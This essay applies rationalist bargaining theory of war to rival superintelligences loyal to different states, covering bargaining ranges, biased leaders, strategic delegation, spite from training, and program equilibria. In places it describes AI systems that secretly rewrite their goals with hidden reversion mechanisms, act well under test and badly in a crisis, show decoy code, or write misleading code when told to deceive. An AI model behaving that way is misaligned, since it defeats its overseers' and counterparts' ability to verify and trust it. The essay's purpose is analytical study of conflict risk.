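# Conflict and bargaining between rival superintelligences loyal to different states

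## Why would two rational rivals ever go to war?

Two rival states each have a superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The states have a dispute, such as one over territory or a resource. Each system is state-loyal, meaning it works to advance its state's interests as that state's authorities or people define them. The two systems could negotiate a settlement, deter each other with threats, or fight.

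The *principal* of an AI system is the person or body it acts for, which here is the state. An AI system is *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its principal wants. For now, it is simplest to assume that both systems are intent-aligned, so that a state and its system count as one player.

No superintelligence exists as of late 2026, but researchers take the possibility of war between them seriously, mostly because of the stakes. In a draft paper on how many superintelligences to expect, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that superintelligences acting on their own to gain and keep power would shape the future more or less exclusively. They think humanity would be safer with several than with one, unless the several fight long wars in which humans become civilian casualties. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) start from a similar worry in *When does technical work to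 reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* and ask whether very capable AI systems would avoid such wars without help. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better.) All of this work borrows a theory that political scientists developed for human states, and nobody has been able to test it on superintelligences.

### The bargaining range

War is costly, and both sides know this before it begins, so why don't they agree in advance on roughly what the fighting would have decided? The political scientist James Fearon gave this puzzle its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He treats war as a costly lottery and asks when two states could both prefer that lottery to a deal.

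Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war over it with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything, and war would cost each side 10. So A expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both sides would therefore do better than war with any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70. These splits form the *bargaining range*. Its width, 20, is the combined cost of war, which the two sides save by not fighting. In general, if p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two costs as fractions of the prize, the range for A's share runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. It exists whenever fighting costs either side anything.

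An explanation of war between rational states has to show why they fail to find a deal inside the range, or fail to keep one. The common explanation that one side stood to gain more than it would lose is not enough. In the example, A expects to gain 60 from war and lose 10, for a net 50, but it would still rather have 55 without a fight. The lack of a world government to stop A doesn't explain war either, because it makes an attack possible without making 50 better than 55.

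Fearon assumes that both states know there is some true probability of victory, even if their own estimates differ, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided finely enough for some split to fall within the bargaining range. He also treats each state as a single decision-maker, which leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer for it, though he thinks such cases are very important in practice. The cost of 10 in the model measures the harm of war relative to how much a state values the prize. A state that cares enormously about the prize therefore has a small cost, however bad the destruction, and its bargaining range is narrow.

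### Secrets and bluffs

*Private information* is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. With private information about strength, A might still put its chance of victory at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.7. A then wants at least 50 and B at least 60, and no division of 100 satisfies both.

Two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate of their odds of winning, an argument that Fearon takes from the economist John Harsanyi. If their estimates differ, at least one side must know something the other doesn't. They could then share what they know, agree on the odds, and again find the range of deals that both prefer to war. Ignorance alone therefore doesn't explain the war, and the explanation has to include a reason to keep quiet or lie.

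States have reasons to misrepresent their strength. Some exaggerate it, because a state that looks stronger gets a better deal. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, recalls that the Soviet Union purportedly flew the same planes over a military parade twice to make its air force look larger. Other states hide a strength because it is more useful if their rivals don't know about it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and had built its plan on it. The Russians would have had no reason to believe a Japanese claim that they were overconfident, and proving it would have meant revealing the plan.

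Uncertainty about resolve can lead to war even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. In the example, suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10 or 30. B will concede up to 70 if its cost is 10, and up to 90 if its cost is 30. If A demands 70, it is certain to get it. Demanding 90 gets A 90 if B's cost is high, but leads to a war worth 50 to A if it is low. If A puts the chance that B's cost is high at 0.6, demanding 90 is worth 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74 on average, which is more than 70. If A is rational, it will therefore demand 90, accepting a 40 percent risk of war for an expected gain of 4.

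A cannot find out whether B is ready to fight by asking, because B would say yes either way. Fearon proves a version of this. In his model, if announcements have no direct effect on either side's gains or losses and A does not choose its demand at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as it would be without announcements. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and such actions tend to bring war closer.

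Delaney expects AI to make the problem worse. Satellites can count tanks and roughly measure the size of a data centre, but they don't show which algorithms run inside it or what the resulting system can do. The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI capabilities are hard to measure and that a war fought with new kinds of weapons would be hard to forecast. He is writing about conflict between AI systems and humanity, but the measurement problem also applies to two systems loyal to different states. He also worries that humans and AIs would analyse the same information in very different ways, but this applies less to two superintelligences, since they might reason alike.

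However, private information cannot fully explain why rational rivals fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that it explains long wars badly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows quite well what the other can do. It also gives an odd account of 1939. In the standard models, a state that learns exactly what its rival wants always prefers to concede it. But Hitler's occupation of the rest of Czechoslovakia made Britain more certain of his aims, and this made it more willing to fight.

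### Promises that do not bind

A *credible commitment* is a promise or threat that others have reason to believe will be carried out. Without one, two sides may agree on every number, including the bargaining range, and still fight. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers in a place with no sheriff. Each would rather live in peace than face a shootout, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later.

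In the example, suppose that striking first improves a state's odds, so that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. A could then expect 65 from striking first, and B could expect 45. A split that tempted neither side to attack would have to give them 110 in total, but there are only 100 to divide. Both would still do better with a 60–40 split than in a war in which they attack at the same moment, but neither can trust the other not to strike first. If striking first shifts the odds by only 0.05 either way, a safe split still exists, though the range for A's share shrinks from 50–70 to 55–65. Fearon thinks this milder effect is the realistic one. Even in 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he does not find them concluding that this alone made war unavoidable.

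An attack of this kind is *preemptive*, meaning that a state attacks because its rival's own attack seems imminent. A state starts a *preventive war* to stop a rival from growing stronger. In *Preventive War*, the political scientist Jack Levy writes that preemptors do not want war but feel that they have no choice, while preventers do want a war in the short term. Preventive war is also a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot bind itself to restraint once it is strong. Fearon considers it historically more common and more important than preemptive war. Writers on AI often blur the terms. Delaney, for instance, calls a war to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence "pre-emptive", though by Levy's definition it would be preventive.

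The AI case is unusual because the shift in power could be so large. A *decisive strategic advantage* is enough power for one side to impose its preferred outcome on all others and keep that position. A state with this advantage could ignore every treaty it had signed while gaining it, because nobody could punish it. Delaney estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a state would gain such an advantage if it alone developed superintelligence. A reader who had spent some time on the question put the chance below 10 percent, since most of the weapons people imagine would not reliably destroy a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Both estimates are personal judgements with no measurement behind them, and which is closer to the truth matters a great deal for how dangerous the period before the first superintelligence would be.

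Indivisible prizes look at first like a separate cause of war. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and two states may both claim a holy site that neither will share. If the 100 points can't be divided, no split falls between 50 and 70. Fearon accepted this logic but doubted that it explains many wars, since states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or take turns.

Powell goes further and removes indivisibility from the list of separate causes. If the two states draw lots, with a 0.6 chance that A gets the whole prize, the draw is worth 60 to A and 40 to B. War is worth 50 and 30, so both prefer the draw. But if A loses, it gets nothing by accepting the result and expects 50 from fighting, so it will fight. B knows this beforehand, so the lottery is worthless unless something binds the loser. Powell compares it to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only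 if neither can go to court when it loses. An indivisible prize therefore causes war only where no lottery is binding, which makes it a commitment problem like the others.

### Miscoordination

Even if A and B have no secrets and could keep any promise, they still have to agree on one of many possible divisions. If A holds out for 65 and B for 40, each demand would leave the other side more than war would, but the two add up to 105 when there is only 100 to divide. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* builds on Fearon's taxonomy and includes this problem, *miscoordination*, as another cause of war. Clifton sees the main danger as each side committing to its demand before learning the other's.

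Political scientists have been sceptical that coordination failure explains war between rational states. Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states whose only problem was coordination would fail to solve it, given that they can talk. Powell mentions coordination as a possible third cause of war, which Fearon had suggested to him in correspondence, but finds it a weak explanation because it must account for why the players would end up with a bad outcome when a better one was available to both. Clifton answers that rationality, in the sense of maximising expected utility, does not guarantee that a player guesses the other's strategy correctly. In the game of Chicken, if each driver thinks it likely enough that the other will swerve, both will drive straight on without either making an error of logic.

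With miscoordination added, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni believe that the list of causes is complete except for a few implausible cases. The argument is informal and goes roughly like this:

- Begin with games in which every player knows everything relevant. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is the best reply to the others'. A theorem by Kalai and colleagues (2010) covers players who can make conditional commitments ("I will cooperate if you do") and can draw lots together. For them, any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone is an equilibrium. So if every equilibrium of such a game is wasteful, then either the players cannot commit, or the prize is indivisible and they cannot draw lots.
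- Now let players have secrets. This adds one cause, private information that they cannot or will not disclose.
- Those are all the games with no good equilibrium. In the rest a good one exists and the players miss it. They might both settle on a worse equilibrium, which Clifton thinks unlikely. They might miscoordinate. Or a player might refuse to cooperate because it suspects that the other punishes cooperators, which is possible on paper and hard to believe.

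The list covers only wars that are costly to everyone who fights them. A spiteful state, one that counts its rival's losses as its own gains, may not find war costly at all. Clifton considers the pure form unlikely, but weaker forms still shrink the range. If the harm that war does to B were worth 8 to A, A's net cost of fighting would fall from 10 to 2, and the range would shrink from 50–70 to 58–70. A liking for risk also narrows the range.

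Even a complete list of causes cannot predict which crises will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a later article on Fearon's theory, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares the outbreak of any particular war to a coin toss. Fearon had already conceded that secrets and the lack of an enforcer are always present between states, so they cannot by themselves explain why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't. Explaining that requires looking at quantities such as the size of a shift in power or the cost of fighting relative to the stakes.

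### What greater intelligence might change

Two general staffs with the same facts may forecast a war differently simply because the problem is too hard for them. Fearon does not count this as a rational cause of war, but he suspects that it explains more disagreements about strength than secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders would lower their estimate of their own chances when a rival stood firm in a crisis, and he knew of no clear case of this. Two superintelligences with the same data should disagree much less, so this source of war ought to shrink.

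Intelligence helps with secrets and broken promises only if the systems can use it to prove their claims or bind themselves to their commitments. Clifton suggests that they might let each other inspect copies of themselves, or build a new system together whose goal is to carry out their treaty. The researcher Allan Dafoe coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the optimistic view that sufficiently advanced AI systems would be extremely good at cooperating with one another. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* cites this hypothesis but doesn't rely on it. A system might be able to start a destructive war some time before it could make itself transparent to a rival, and taking the time to become transparent could mean falling behind. Some facts about a very complex system's willingness to fight may also take too many resources for anyone to verify.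 Partial progress could even backfire, since a state whose threats had become more credible might make more of them.

Miscoordination is harder to remove because each side, however intelligent, may have to commit itself before it knows what the other has committed to. Spite and a taste for risk are preferences, and a more intelligent system could act on them more effectively. Peace between two state-loyal superintelligences therefore depends on whether they could learn to prove what they know and bind themselves to their promises before they were able to fight. It also depends on what would protect them from the causes of war that proof and binding promises don't remove.

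## How does loyalty to a state change the payoffs?

In the example of the 100-point prize, each state loses 10 points by fighting. These points stand for deaths, ruined cities and lost trade, which fall unevenly on the people within a state. A state-loyal system counts these losses only as far as they matter to whomever it serves.

### Loyal to whom?

A system that is "loyal to the state" may be loyal to the leader, the government in office, the constitution or the population. Suppose that A's system serves only A's leader, who values the prize as much as the country does but bears only a fifth of the cost of war, or 2 points instead of 10. His system then demands at least 58, and the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to 58–70. If being at war also helped him stay in power, and he valued that at 15 points, his system would demand at least 73. B would concede no more than 70, so there would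 be no deal, although both populations would prefer many possible deals to war.

A leader can also fear war more than the citizens do. If he would lose his office after a defeat, and he values it at 25 points, the 40 percent chance of defeat adds 10 points to the 2 he already expects to lose personally from war. His system would then settle for 48.

Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War* (2007), call this gap between leader and country *political bias*. They measure it as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the country's wealth at risk. A ruler who owns 10 percent of the country's wealth and would keep 30 percent of the spoils has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs gains and losses as the country as a whole would. Jackson and Morelli prove that two countries with such leaders never fight if they can pay each other and the recipient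 can bind itself to peace. They suggest that this may be why democracies rarely fight one another, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased. But two democracies could still go to war if their leaders were biased enough.

A system loyal to the government in office may try to keep that government in power. Jackson and Morelli note that a leader sometimes wins re-election more easily if the country is at war when people vote. Such a system might therefore consider the timing of a war as well as the losses it would cause, and give little weight to losses that would come after the government had left office.

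A constitution specifies who may decide on war and how, but not how to value outcomes such as the destruction of a city. A system loyal to a constitution might refuse to attack without the legislature's consent, which would make some wars less likely. However, some constitutions forbid the government to give up territory. A system that followed such a rule strictly would reject a division of land that both populations preferred to war, unless the two sides could settle the dispute with money or something else.

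A system loyal to the population comes closest to counting all 10 points, but someone has to decide how to add up the interests of millions of people. If the system follows the typical voter, and most voters live far from the fighting, it may undercount the losses of soldiers and border towns. The system also gives no weight to the other state's dead unless its own people care about them.

Even peace between systems loyal to leaders could be bad for citizens. If the systems agreed not to fight, their leaders could divide the gains between themselves and use the same systems to stay in power.

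### Own gains and relative gains

Now suppose that both systems are loyal to their populations and count the full cost of war to them. They can still differ in how they feel about the rival's share. Let each side's payoff be its own share minus a weight α times the rival's share. War destroys 10 on each side, so on average it leaves A with 50 and B with 30. To A, war is therefore worth 50 − 30α, while a peaceful division that gives A a share s is worth s − α(100 − s). A accepts the division if

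s ≥ (50 + 70α) / (1 + α),

and by the same reasoning B accepts it if

s ≤ (70 + 50α) / (1 + α).

| α | What each system wants | Shares for A that both accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | The largest total for both populations | 0–100 |
| 0 | The largest share for its own state | 50–70 |
| 0.5 | Its own share, minus half of the rival's | about 56.7–63.3 |
| 1 | The largest lead over the rival | 60 only |

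Two systems that serve humanity as a whole have an α of −1. Any peaceful division is worth 100 to both of them and war is worth 80, so neither has a reason to fight. This assumes they agree on what is good for humanity. If A's system believed that people everywhere would be much better off under A's government, it would care who got the prize, and war could again look worthwhile.

When α is 0, each system values only its own state's gains, which gives the original range of 50–70. It places no value on hurting the rival, so it would accept an offer that made the rival richer as long as its own state gained too.

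At an α of 1, each system cares only about the gap between its share and its rival's. A 60–40 division puts A ahead by 20, and so does war on average, because it takes 10 from each side and leaves the gap unchanged. Neither system therefore counts the destruction as a loss, and 60–40 is the only division that neither would fight to change. At an α of 1.5, A demands at least 62 and B concedes at most 58, so no division satisfies both and they fight.

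A higher α also leaves less room for error. When α is 0, A's estimate of its chance of winning can exceed B's by up to 20 percentage points before the range disappears. At 0.5 the margin is about 7 points. At 1, where each superintelligence wants the largest lead, the margin is zero and they would have to agree exactly on the odds.

Researchers disagree about how large α would be for real states. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay about two states that each develop an AGI under their control, assumes that states maximise their relative power. This assumption comes from the political scientist John Mearsheimer's theory of offensive realism, in which states care more about security than about prosperity. Taken literally, it means that α is 1. The essay mentions an exception, American and European policy towards China in the 1990s and 2000s, but treats such exceptions as temporary.

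It also matters why a state cares about relative power. If A fears B's gains only because a richer B could threaten it later, a lasting and binding agreement would remove much of that fear and lower α. Prestige is harder to bargain over, because no treaty can satisfy two states that both want to be the leading power. Indivisible territory is also hard to bargain over, because the two sides would have to draw lots for it. For both to accept the draw, A's chance of winning would have to be between about 57 and 63 percent at an α of 0.5, and exactly 60 percent at an α of 1.

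### Would a weighted lottery make loyalty irrelevant?

One could object that the systems' loyalties hardly matter, since even two systems with completely opposed plans for a territory should prefer drawing lots to a destructive war. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* makes a similar point about AI systems and humans, saying that economic models of war do not generally predict fighting just because the two parties have different utility functions (numerical measures of how good each outcome is).

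The objection is right about systems that value only their own state's gains, and about some spiteful ones. If A's weight is a and B's weight is b, the two conditions above can both hold whenever a × b is at most 1, however much or little war would harm either side. A system with a weight of zero can therefore always reach a deal with a spiteful rival, though the deal may be barely better for it than war. Systems with weights of 2 and 0.5 can also settle with each other.

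Beyond that limit the lottery fails, because each side values the other's losses so much that it no longer counts the destruction as waste. The lottery can also fail when a system serves a leader who profits from the fighting itself. And like any lottery between states, it is useless if nothing makes the loser accept the result.

Some parties might reject the draw whatever its odds. Clifton describes an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement but its preferred one. Two such agents with different preferred settlements would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to commit itself. A state that regarded a piece of land as sacred might instruct its system to act this way. Clifton thinks the extreme case is unlikely, and a state would have to be willing to accept the harm that endless punishment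 did to itself. Milder versions seem easier to imagine. For example, a government that had promised its people never to gamble with the land could find a lottery harder to accept than a risky war.

### Sending a tougher negotiator

A state that places no value on its rival's losses might still want a system that does. Suppose that two systems with full information always agree on the midpoint of the range. If both have an α of 0, A gets 60. If only A's system has an α of 1.5, the range becomes 62–70 and A gets 66. If only B's system does, the range becomes 50–58 and A gets 54. If both systems do, they go to war, and A gets 50 and B gets 30 on average.

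Each state gains 6 points if it alone sends a tough system, but each loses 10 if both do. If A knows that B's system is tough, A does better with a mild one, which gives it 54 points instead of 50. This is a game of Chicken, so each state wants to install a tough system first and let the other adapt.

Economists call this *strategic delegation*: a principal gives its agent goals that differ from the principal's own in order to change how a rival behaves. Thomas Schelling recognised in 1960 that committing to such goals can be an advantage. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) models two firms that can both do this. Each owner wants only profit but can reward a manager for a mixture of profit and sales. The managers learn each other's incentives before deciding how much to produce. A manager with a sales bonus produces more than one who is paid only for profit,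 and the rival's manager, who knows this, cuts production to limit the fall in price.

In a simple case of their model, two identical firms sell in a market where the price starts 30 above the cost of making one unit and falls by 1 for each unit sold. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns 100. If only one owner offers a sales bonus, and sets it at the best possible level, that owner's firm earns 112.5 and the other earns 56.25. If both owners choose their bonuses in this way, each firm earns 72. Both owners would be better off if neither offered a bonus, but neither wants to be the only one without it.

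The result depends on how the rival responds. Fershtman and Judd find that when firms sell differentiated products and compete on price, owners want their managers to be less aggressive, because a manager who keeps prices high encourages the other to do the same, and both firms gain. By the same reasoning, a state benefits from a tough negotiator if the rival yields to toughness, but may do better with a mild one if the rival responds in kind. The 100-point example assumes that the rival yields as long as a deal is possible.

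Jackson and Morelli apply the idea to war. In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each a tenth of its wealth, and the winner also takes 40 percent of what the loser had. An unbiased leader would not attack, but would pay up to 10 to avoid a war. Each country then chooses a leader with a bias of 1 or 3. If both choose 1, there is peace and neither pays. If only one chooses 3, it receives a payment of 10 and ends up with 110, while the other keeps 90. If both choose 3, they fight, and each can expect to have 90 left.

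Jackson and Morelli expect one country to pick a biased leader and the other an unbiased one. But the country that pays ends up with 90, the same as it would expect from war, so on these numbers it would lose nothing by choosing a biased leader too. In the more general version of their model, war between two very biased leaders can be an equilibrium, though they consider this less reasonable than the outcomes in which one side pays. But when the payoffs are this close, a little pride or a small mistake could be enough to cause a war.

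Uncertainty makes war even more likely. Jackson and Morelli also consider a case in which the winner might take either 40 or 60 percent of the loser's wealth, and the countries must choose their leaders before they know which. A leader with a bias of 3 gains the first country 10 if the spoils are small, but causes a war if they are large. A leader with a bias of 2 gains it 5 if the spoils are small and 10 if they are large, and always avoids war. With these numbers, the first country prefers the leader with a bias of 3 whenever small spoils are more than 80 percent likely, so it may accept an almost 20 percent risk of war.

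Enforceable treaties help make a biased leader worth choosing, because a country gains from one only if the other side can pay for peace and can be relied on to do so. Jackson and Morelli conclude that having such treaties available may indirectly cause war. This weakens the hope that superintelligences will keep the peace through binding agreements. Better treaties would make a dispute easier to settle, but they would also give both states more reason to build a system that bargains hard.

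A later article, *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, extends the model to a leader who stays in power for a long time. It finds that a country that can select its leader always picks one biased towards war, and that war sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay. An AI system could stay in its post longer than any human ruler, so peace in the first few years would be weak evidence that selecting it had been safe.

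### Could a state tune its system, and would the rival notice?

A government could in principle train a system to have whatever α it liked, though it can't rewrite an ambassador's preferences. The system might also change itself. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that an AGI might alter its own utility function to bargain better. (The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.) For this to make sense, they say, the system must expect that changing its goals would serve its present ones better, it must care how others treat it, and others must be able to observe its goals at least in part.

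A superintelligence with no serious rival would have little reason to change its own preferences to bargain better. Miller and colleagues think that one facing a few powerful rivals probably would, and two superintelligences loyal to different states would be in this position. In their example, two parties divide $100 and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A system that would find anything below 80 percent unbearable will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two systems with that preference will both get nothing.

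The rival will concede more only if it knows about the change. If A secretly raises its system's α to 1, the system will refuse anything below 60. B, still believing that A would settle for 50, might offer 55 and end up at war. Raising α in secret therefore makes war more likely without improving A's deal. For this reason, the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model want their managers' incentives to be common knowledge. Fershtman and Judd expect repeated dealings to reveal those incentives anyway.

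States might find it harder to convince each other that their systems have changed. A would do best if B wrongly believed that A's system had become tougher, since A could then back down if B called the bluff. B would know this and look for evidence that A could not fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that systems could show each other their code, or submit it to a program that reveals only their goals. They also point out that a system could sincerely change its goals but contain a hidden mechanism that later switches them back, perhaps without knowing that the mechanism was there. B would then have to search for a mechanism that even A's system might be unable to find.

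State A would also be taking a risk with a system that really wanted B to lose, because the system would keep wanting this after the negotiation, when A's people might prefer trade or an alliance. Fershtman and Judd's managers are easier to control because they only follow a pay scheme, which the owner can change in the next contract.

### How training could select for spite

A state might end up with a spiteful system without intending to. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023), call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. This includes hatred of a particular group, which for a system loyal to one state could be the rival state's population.

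One way in which spite could arise is through training that rewards an agent for beating others. Suppose that developers train several agents together and keep the one with the highest score. If fᵢ is the score of agent i, the chance that they keep agent 1 is

P(f₁ = maxᵢ fᵢ),

the probability that no other agent has a higher score. Agent 1 can raise this chance by doing better itself or by making the others do worse. If it has 50 points and its opponent has 55, it loses. If it can spend 1 point to destroy 10 of the opponent's, it wins by 49 to 45. After many rounds of selection, an agent that simply likes to harm its opponents may do as well as one that works out each time whether harm would help.

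The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld describes the same incentive in tournaments between programs, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*. If organisers reward only rank, a program benefits from hurting an opponent whenever this does little damage to its own score. The effect weakens as the number of participants grows, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival. With only two participants, the contest is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A state that trained its negotiator against a simulation of one rival, and rewarded it for the size of its lead, would train it to have an α of 1.

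Oesterheld's remedy is to split the participants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing from an opponent's losses. Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for their absolute scores, or giving them some credit for benefiting others. Using absolute scores would mean rewarding a state's negotiator for the deal's value to the state, without subtracting what the rival got.

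Spite could also come from sources other than relative scoring. Training might favour an agent that seems willing to bear heavy losses in a conflict, because others give in to it. An agent that imitates people may learn from those who retaliate even when retaliation does them no good. Developers could also fail to notice that agents are disposed to punish excessively. If agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever, no agent betrays another during training, so the developers never see how harsh the punishment would be.

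Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, also find it plausible that competitive training could make AI systems vengeful, aggressive or spiteful, as evolution may have done to humans. The case for this rests mainly on game theory and the comparison with evolution. Macé and colleagues leave designing concrete tests for spite to future work and say it is very unclear how training details would affect the goals of a system that had already failed to adopt the ones its developers intended.

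If a state makes its system less spiteful and the rival system can see this, the rival may offer it a worse deal. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not know what determines a system's preferences. Superintelligences that could inspect each other would know more, so the effect could be larger for them, and a state might be reluctant to make its system less spiteful unless its rival did the same. The state would also want its system to keep punishing some hostile acts, and its developers would need a way to tell useful deterrence from a desire for revenge.

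## Could the systems find a settlement that human diplomats would miss?

Japan could not have proved its strength to Russia before the war of 1904 without revealing its war plan, and diplomats often face the same problem. Two superintelligences might handle it better, because a program can read another program, copy itself and delete the copy afterwards.

### Better forecasts

A superintelligence could probably forecast a war more accurately than human generals, even without help from the other side. Suppose A's generals give A a 75 percent chance of winning, while B's generals give A 50 percent. If the stakes are worth 100 points and each side would lose 10 points by fighting, A demands at least 65 and B concedes at most 60, so they fight. Working from the same satellite images and trade records, A's system might put A's chance at 62 percent and B's system might put it at 58. A would then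 accept as little as 52, and B would concede up to 68.

Better forecasting doesn't reveal secrets, however. If B has a weapon that has left no trace in A's data, A's forecast will be wrong however well its system reasons. The system may realise that B could be hiding something, but it still has to choose between a modest demand and a larger one that risks war. To remove that risk, B has to prove to A what weapons it has.

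### Reading the rival's code

B could let A's system read the code and weights of B's system. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a neural network behaves. A might then learn what information B's system has and what it would fight for.

But a system could read its rival's weights and still not know what the rival will do. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, note that a network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters. They doubt that independently trained systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had deliberately coordinated. Rival states would have to coordinate on their most secret systems, probably long before a crisis. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly argues that requiring systems to reveal their source code may be impractical and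 that different systems may implement commitments in incompatible ways.

A could run B's system on test cases, but a system that can tell a test from a real crisis can behave well in one and badly in the other, and a superintelligence may be good at telling them apart. B could also show A a decoy, a peaceful program that doesn't control B's weapons. DiGiovanni and Clifton list a related practical obstacle, which is that a player has to demonstrate that the code it has shown really governs its behaviour. If B does share its real code, A may learn B's secrets from it without giving up any of its own.

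### Programs that can recognise each other

Suppose for now that two programs can read each other reliably. They could then escape a trap that catches human negotiators. Take the earlier example in which striking first improves a state's odds, with a 60–40 split on the table. The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B holds fire | B strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds fire | 60, 40 | 35, 45 |
| A strikes | 65, 15 | 50, 30 |

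Each state does better by striking, whatever the other does, but both prefer the split to a war in which they attack at the same time. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and because the states play it only once, neither can punish the other in a later round.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. Suppose both states submit this program: "Hold fire if the other program is identical to this one. Otherwise, strike." The programs match, so both hold fire, and A gets 60 while B gets 40. If either state submits a different program, the other's program strikes. A would get at most 50 by switching and B at most 30, so neither state wants to switch, provided that the programs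 really control the weapons.

This equilibrium is fragile because the two texts must match exactly. If A's programmers add a comment or an extra space, two programs with the same peaceful purpose will attack each other. States that develop their systems separately and in secret would never produce identical programs by accident. They would have to draft one together, and by then they would have done much of the negotiating.

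*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, LaVictoire and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that prove theorems about each other instead of comparing source code. One such program holds fire if it can prove that the other will hold fire against it, and strikes otherwise. When two of these programs meet, the reasoning looks circular, because each holds fire only if it first proves that the other does.

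Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs hold fire". If a proof of it exists, both programs will find the proof and hold fire, which makes the statement true. The formal system can prove that conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs hold fire. The programs then find this proof and hold fire. The result also holds for programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, an attacker can never trick such a program into holding fire.

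Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked results of this kind by computer and settled an open question about a more trusting program, which holds fire unless it can prove that the other will strike. When this program meets the cautious one described above, it holds fire and the cautious one strikes. In the table, a state that trusted its rival in this way would get its worst outcome, 35 for A or 15 for B.

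Proving theorems about a large neural network may be far harder than proving them about a few lines of code. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a simpler program that simulates its opponent. With a small probability, it holds fire without running the simulation. Otherwise it simulates what the other program would do against it and copies the answer. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. If it is 5 percent, the chain of simulations ends after 20 steps on average, and each program in the chain then copies the answer "hold fire". An attacker can exploit this only slightly. If A's program always struck, it would get 65 in 5 percent of cases and 50 in the rest, or 50.75 on average, which is less than the 60 it would get by holding fire.

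A simulating program treats two programs that act alike in the same way, so an extra space in the code does no harm. However, *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows that simulating programs cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's can unless they share a source of random numbers. A program might also notice that it is inside a simulation, hold fire there and strike in reality. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's version, the programs never learn how deep in the chain of simulations they are.

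### Language models as readers of code

Language models can already read and write simple programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced class names that hinted at the strategy, and 84 percent of the time when they had scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

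Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. The agents rewrote their programs over ten matches and could read the opponent's program from the previous match. Some had instructions only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but did not score much better than their opponents. In a simulation of long-run competition, honest and deceptive agents could each take over in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a harder game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their score replaced both.

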